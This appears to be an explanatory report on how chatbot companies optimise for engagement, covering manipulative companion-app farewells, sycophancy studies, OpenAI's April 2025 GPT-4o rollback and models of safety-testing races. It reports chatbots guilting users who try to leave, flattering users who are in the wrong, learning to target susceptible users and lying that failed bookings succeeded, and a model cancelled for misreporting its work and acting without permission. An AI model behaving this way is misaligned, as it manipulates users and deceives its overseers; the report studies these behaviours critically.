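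Chai stated its principles more formally in July 2026, while Apple was reviewing its app. In PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), the company calls human benefit its guiding principle and announces a new safety system, which it tested by red teaming. It also says Chai is designed to be "the most engaging social AI". It doesn't explain what happens when a more engaging reply would be less beneficial.

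### Meta's version

Meta, a much larger company, uses similar methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained raters picked the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Another model predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1. Meta used these predictions, along with predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up, to choose which replies to train on.

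Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. It measured breadth, roughly the share of days on which a person used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The twelfth version was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 71% of the time, far more than usual. But when Meta released it, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had produced replies that scored well without appealing to people. Meta now aims to keep such win rates below 65% to protect engagement, and any benefit to users is incidental.

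Meta's two measures are close to the pair that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. By that standard, Meta's results look fairly good, because people used the characters more and on more days. But a week gives users little time to tire of the characters and quit.

Meta also used filters to reject unsafe messages and replies, and new versions had to pass red teaming before release. It counted "preachy" replies and unnecessary refusals as faults. Both can be real faults, but a team trying to reduce them while increasing engagement has to avoid removing justified warnings too.

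Meta adjusted its model's use of images as well as its text. The model can send a picture without being asked when it predicts that one would enrich the conversation, and Nie and colleagues write that image generation contributed significantly to engagement.

### Replies to people who say goodbye

Under Chai's 2023 labels, a reply to "goodbye" counts as a failure if the user leaves and a success if the user stays for K more messages. Training on such labels could easily favour replies that make leaving harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for such replies in commercial apps and then tested their effect.

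In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye 11% to 23% of the time, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave, especially from the most involved users.

For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people classified the answers. They counted an answer as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

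| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37% for the first five apps and 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The audit can't show that anyone designed these replies. Users write the characters on several of the apps, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce a clingy goodbye without being designed to. Chai has long trained for engagement but had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five, which counts against a simple link between the two. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a company can evidently avoid them.

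Talkie had 11 million monthly users when Apple removed it from its App Store in November 2026 (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Apple cited sexual content. Users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart reportedly average more than 70 minutes a day, according to company documents described in *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (IANS, 2026).

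De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies or a plainer farewell, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

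| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
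| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more activity after the goodbye. In their published averages, the hint led to about 16 times as many messages, seven times as many words and six times as much time. The starting numbers were very small, so the hint kept people for only 82 seconds longer. But an app can use it at the end of every session, and someone who has stayed may well start a new topic.

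Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra activity under any of the tactics. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed users sent a quick retort and left. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In these, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite about it, and some tried to reassure the chatbot.

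Pleading, complaining and grabbing all made people more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app. The hint was the most effective at keeping people talking, and it had neither effect. If customers left in protest, companies would therefore have a reason to drop the cruder tactics but not the most effective one.

The hint also works without an existing bond. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, it worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. All of these experiments used paid adults and a companion that was new to them, so none tested teenagers or people who had talked to the same character for months. The quitting scores are based on what people said they would do after reading about an invented app.

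### Rewards, levels and other features

Companies also build features around the conversation. The audit by Rauh and colleagues, introduced in the last section, shows how common the main ones were in five companion apps in late 2025.

| Feature | Apps that had it |
|---|---|
| Nudges to come back regularly | All five |
| In-app currency for the day's first visit | Linky, Paradot, Replika |
| Levels that rate the "relationship" with a character | Linky, Paradot, Replika |
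| Currency for trying particular features | HiWaifu, Linky, Paradot |
| Public usage figures and ratings for characters | HiWaifu, Linky, Paradot |
| Currency for turning on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
| Currency for inviting friends | HiWaifu, Paradot |
| Leaderboard of users | Linky |

Daily rewards work much like streaks, which count consecutive days of use: users lose something if they skip a day. Relationship levels turn affection into something like a game score. Paradot users collect "relationship points", and higher levels in these apps unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Replika also shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys it something. HiWaifu and Linky show sexualised content on their opening screens, even to users who haven't looked for it.

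Many of the designs are more ordinary. Of the 100 that affected users' choices, 53 presented the options unequally, often with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. Replika had 50 of the 187 designs in the two main categories, and the other four chatbots had between 31 and 37 each.

The researchers also told each app that they planned to cancel and delete it. Nomi's character asked them not to go and said it would miss them, while Linky's and Replika's asked why. These were single replies, but they resemble the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected in a study that didn't include Nomi or Linky.

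Rauh and colleagues recorded what a new user sees but didn't test how users respond, so their counts can't show which features keep people talking. An app with more screens also gives researchers more to count. Beauchamp says that almost everything Chai tries fails to change its numbers, which suggests caution about assuming that any given feature works.

### Memory, voice and notifications

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give it a memory, an app saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it replies. This is useful in any chatbot. A pupil revising for an exam doesn't have to explain the syllabus every evening, and someone with a nut allergy doesn't have to mention it before each recipe.

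The same notes can make a user feel known, and they make it harder to leave, because a rival app would have to start from nothing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people put up with more unwanted conversation when their alternative is worse. Replika also has a "diary" in which the character describes what it did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seem to encourage the user to discuss a particular topic or reveal more about themselves.

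Speech lets people use a chatbot while cooking or practise a foreign language, and it helps those who find reading or typing difficult. It may also make a companion feel more like a person. Chai spent three months adding speech, but an A/B test found no change in any of the company's measures. Only 10 to 15% of users tried the feature, and they used it 10 to 15% of the time, so Chai removed it. The result applies to one app and the voices available then, but it is evidence that making a chatbot sound more human doesn't automatically keep people using it for longer.

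A character's claims about itself may matter more than how it sounds. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 examples of human-like design, 109 of them from Paradot and Replika. The most common kind presented the character as having feelings, wishes or bodily needs such as hunger. The second most common suggested that it could act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee with the user. A warm manner can make it easier to practise a difficult conversation or talk about a bad day, but a claim to be lonely gives the user a reason to stay that is unrelated to what they wanted from the conversation.

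Notifications reach people who aren't using the app. They can remind someone to revise or tell them that a long task has finished. Companion apps also use them to start conversations. One such app, Linky, sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and it was hard to tell whether they came from AI characters or other people. Turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. A message from a character who claims to be worried about the user may appeal to impulse before the user has thought about whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute that decision to system 2, or deliberate thinking.

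## What happens when a chatbot is trained on what users like?

A company can train a chatbot on users' approval, measured by thumbs-up clicks, star ratings or choices between two replies, instead of training it to prolong conversations. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and a thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked a reply, so a chatbot can earn approval by agreeing whether or not the user is right. This can happen even if the company chose approval because it seemed safer and didn't want users to become dependent.

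Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask a chatbot whether they behaved well in a quarrel, and 40 of them didn't. People who hear they were right give a thumbs-up 90% of the time if it's true and 80% if it isn't. People who hear they were wrong give one 50% of the time. A chatbot that judges every case correctly gets 74 thumbs-up, 54 from the people who behaved well and 20 from those who didn't. One that sides with everybody gets 86, because the second group now gives 32. Training on these ratings would therefore make the chatbot agree with users more often.

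### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how people respond when they do. The researchers gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, thousands of personal questions and statements. Among replies that clearly took a position, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

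The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the same forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The table compares people who got agreement with people who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
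|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about their own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again for similar questions, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

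The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of agreement. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may prefer a chatbot that flatters them to one that condemns them without preferring it to one that is fair-minded. The live experiment also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so a participant's feeling more in the right can't be taken as a sign of worse judgement. The evidence of worse judgement is stronger for the imagined dilemmas, where forum readers had agreed on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

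In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 adults briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. The neutral chatbot offered several points of view, and a second pass through a model removed any remaining words of approval. When participants chose one chatbot to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

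The same team followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had up to twelve conversations about personal matters. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The study found no effect on general mood.

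A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, partly contradicts the findings of Cheng's team. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The two teams asked different questions, so both results could be right. But the gap Cheng and colleagues found probably arose partly because criticism made people more likely to apologise, and not only because agreement made them less likely to.

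In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people also prefer agreement in everyday tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in its default form and with different sets of instructions, including one that told it to put accuracy before agreement. They first ran automated tests, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated views | Accuracy under pressure |
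|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Nearly 400 people then either debated policy questions with one version or used it for feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. But they rated the strongly agreeing version no higher than the default. The researchers also found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their finished emails were. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small effects.

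More flattery doesn't always win more approval, and people may turn against it when they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who found it enthusiastic tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no connection with trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9% of the user discussions it analysed raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive feelings, with some users describing ChatGPT as a form of therapy. A company that trains on ratings would probably learn to avoid gushing praise but would have much less reason to remove agreement that users don't notice.

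### Training that singles out susceptible users

These experiments measured how people reacted to chatbots whose manner the researchers had set in advance. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how a chatbot's behaviour changes when it is trained to win users' approval. The team started with a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. In each round, these simulated users approved or disapproved of the chatbot's replies, and the team trained it towards the approved replies and away from the others.

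The experiments used four situations. In the first, the user wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, and in the second, the user was undecided about it. In the third, the user asked about politics. In the fourth, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed in a way the user couldn't see. When every simulated user rewarded bad replies, the chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged the harmful plans, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

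Not every user would realistically reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It identified them from background descriptions, in which they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other users were independent. The researchers say the result also held when no user was described as gullible.

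An example shows why training leads there. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 approvals, one that gives everyone encouragement gets two, and one that gives each group what it likes gets all 100. The last two approvals add little to the total, but training still rewards the chatbot for getting them, and an average over all users would barely show the change.

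The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and began talking users out of the trip instead. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not worsen, and when 2% of the users in training were susceptible, they did not worsen at all.

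All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules that made some of them reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The researchers also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. A real user's messages contain far more information about that user, often including clues to age and mood. This is worrying for minors, although nobody has run this experiment with minors as the susceptible group.

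### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' approval, and withdrew it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, at more length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

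ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. The new update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

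OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weight could matter. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.60 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.70 and 0.90.

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

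Flattering answers score higher than honest ones once approval counts for more than a quarter of the score. Near that point, a small increase in the weight given to approval could turn a mostly honest chatbot into a mostly flattering one.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and his product team.

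HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge its manner. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. Managers had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. They launched HH, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

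The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI itself said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

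That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but the chatbot was still sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

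### Where OpenAI and the New York Times differ

The two accounts agree on most of the sequence, including the testers' doubts and the reason for launching, but differ most over what the testers said. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" suggests.

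They also describe the A/B test differently. OpenAI says that people who tried the model seemed to like it, and mentions "usage patterns" only in a general list of what such tests measure. The Times adds that HH won partly because people returned to it more often. That detail, which rests on the word of four unnamed employees, makes the launch an example of engagement optimisation as well as a misreading of ratings.

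OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. This was true compared with HH, but OpenAI did not mention the problem with GG that Altman had acknowledged in his post.

Outsiders have had little chance to settle these points. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), written by former American government technologists, noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for independent checks. It also quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed the standing instructions that came with the update. That explanation differs from the one about the new reward signal, so the fault may have had several causes.

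ChatGPT kept growing while the milder version was in use. Willison (2025) quotes Turley as saying that weekly users had grown from 500 million at the end of March to an expected 700 million in early August. These figures show that a sycophantic default didn't drive users away in large numbers, but they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of better coding, better memory or growing interest in AI.

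### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts found it safer, though Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI also began encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions. Its safety researchers had suggested this months earlier, after OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied heavy users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not pursue the idea until reports appeared of how badly some users had been affected.

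Some users disliked GPT-5, which they found colder, and a few said they felt as if they had lost a friend. This is roughly what one would expect from Naveed and Fain's experiment, in which people also rated the less agreeable version worse.

In October, Turley told all staff that OpenAI was in a "Code Orange", facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

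The memo shows that managers saw the safer model's weak appeal as a commercial problem, but not that they made the model less safe to reach the target. There are harmless ways to bring in 5% more people, such as faster answers. In mid-October, though, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become more like a friend again for those who wanted it. By the end of November, users could choose personalities including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

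OpenAI had first promised such a choice after the April rollback, as a way to give users more control. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people, when they can choose a chatbot's manner, choose the one that affirms them, and concluded that style options alone are unlikely to protect users enough. Offering a choice also moves the decision from a company that knows about the problem to users who may not, and lonely teenagers are especially poorly placed to make it.

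The pressure increased in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman ordered a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising. Gizmodo reports that, in the leaked memo, the company promised faster, more reliable answers and more personalisation. Delaying advertising meant giving up income, so OpenAI seems to have cared more at that moment about keeping its audience than about earning money from it.

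### The plan for erotic conversations

In October 2025, Altman also announced that verified adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026, it shelved the plan indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises why OpenAI shelved the feature, as first reported by the Financial Times. Engineers struggled to produce explicit material without illegal content appearing. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment, and some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

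OpenAI's planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT relied on software that estimated users' ages to keep minors out, but the software made too many mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, up to 12 million minors could have gained access. The article also says that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan.

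OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date in September 2026 and the restrictions remained in force. OpenAI held back a feature that might well have raised engagement, but partly because investors expected it to earn little. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a risky feature were expected to earn a lot.

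### How OpenAI tests its models now

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2025, it published results from new test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, comparing the August version of GPT-5's default model with the one launched on 3 October. In an August 2026 update, it added the first tests designed for users under 18. OpenAI now runs safety tests on its models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way.

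The tests of emotional reliance check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules. They should catch a chatbot that encourages someone to depend on it, but they may not catch one that politely agrees with a user who is in the wrong, a behaviour Cheng and colleagues found to be common. Naveed and Fain still found this problem in the default GPT-5.4-mini in 2026, though they tested the model by itself rather than inside ChatGPT.

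OpenAI has also made separate rules for teenagers. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version, launched in August, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and argues that adults deserve the same protection. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that two months after the launch, Common Sense Media found that the teen version's safeguards weren't working as promised.

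OpenAI has since stopped at least one release over a model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled a model due in October 2026. According to the report, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This supports OpenAI's claim that behaviour can now block a launch. But the company also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a dishonest assistant is a bad product, especially for businesses. A harder test would be a model that users love but testers distrust, as in April 2025. No such case has become public since.

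### Is this "healthy engagement"?

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's launch, the company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

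Parts of the record fit this aim. OpenAI replaced a flattering model with a less warm one and accepted the complaints that followed. The Code Orange target was based on the number of users, not the time they spent, so it gave staff no direct reason to lengthen conversations. The A/B test of HH is the clearest conflicting evidence. People came back more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged unfit to use, so a higher return rate didn't show that the product had become more useful. Six months later, the company still set a target for daily users.

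After the rollback, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not reduce flattery, because people didn't tire of it in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on and continued to rate it as more helpful than the others.

Asking whether people did what they came for is a better measure for some uses than for others. A test the next day can show whether a pupil understood quadratic equations. But a 15-year-old who came for reassurance after a fight with a friend will probably say the chat worked if the chatbot took her side.

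## Have companies cut safety testing to release sooner?

If many people settle on the first good chatbot they try, a company could lose more by testing for another month than by releasing its chatbot with the faults that testing would have found. Every company faces the same choice, so they may all test less than any of them would prefer.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They were modelling a race to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

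In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's product succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its product succeeds, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

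Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

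s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, the safety level s is 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own product riskier.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, but its safety level is limited to s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

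| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting. A larger field is then safer, because a weak team taking chances is unlikely to beat everyone else. At μ = 10 and e = 1, for example, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

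### How well the model fits chatbots

The model's assumption that less caution means an earlier finish fits pre-release testing well, but its single prize is a poor match for the chatbot market, which several companies share and where they keep releasing new versions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a closer variant. In each of many rounds, two teams choose whether to follow safety precautions, and they divide a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions doubled a team's speed, it would get two-thirds of the round's benefit against a careful rival, instead of half. The chance of a disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped precautions.

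The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster costs the responsible team everything. When a chatbot harms a teenager, the family bears most of the loss and the company may keep most of its revenue. A small variation on the model, which Armstrong and colleagues don't consider, suggests how much this matters. Suppose a winner whose product does harm loses only a share d of the prize, and the other teams get nothing either way. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety level becomes:

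s = μ/n − (1 − d)/d, or 0 if that is negative

With five teams and μ = 2, safety in the model is 0.40 if the company would lose the whole prize, 0.15 if it would lose 80%, and zero if it would lose less than about 71%. Competition can therefore weaken precautions against harm to users more than precautions against a catastrophe that would also ruin the company.

The effect of what rivals know about each other is less clear. Chatbot companies can try each other's released products but can't see unreleased ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. This conflicts with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest, probably because the firms in the newer model move repeatedly and each has to trust that the other is also going slowly. In the same model, firms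 race indefinitely when the shared risk of disaster is low and don't race when it is high.

There is some evidence that people behave roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game have no customers or regulators to worry about, so the experiment supports the idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices but doesn't show how often companies make them.

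### The launch of GPT-4o

The two best-known accounts of shortened testing both concern OpenAI. The first is about GPT-4o, which the company launched on 13 May 2024. That July, a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with the matter who said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the work into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

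OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", which was "just not the best way to do it". His team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators waiting in several cities. In April, he and company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming.

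That fallback plan is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because it meant a bad result could have changed which model the public got. But the plan protected the launch date as well as the public. The team had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to study the findings.

The Post's account doesn't explain why the date mattered so much. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, offer a reason in the *First Amended Complaint* of their lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Neither claim appears in the Post's article, and Held's statement that OpenAI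 cut no corners came before the lawsuit. If the parents are right about Google, the episode resembles the version of the 2013 model in which all competitors know each other's capability and a leader with a close rival has little room for caution.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, as saying he had seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders left in February 2024, so his remark concerns earlier products, not the week in May.

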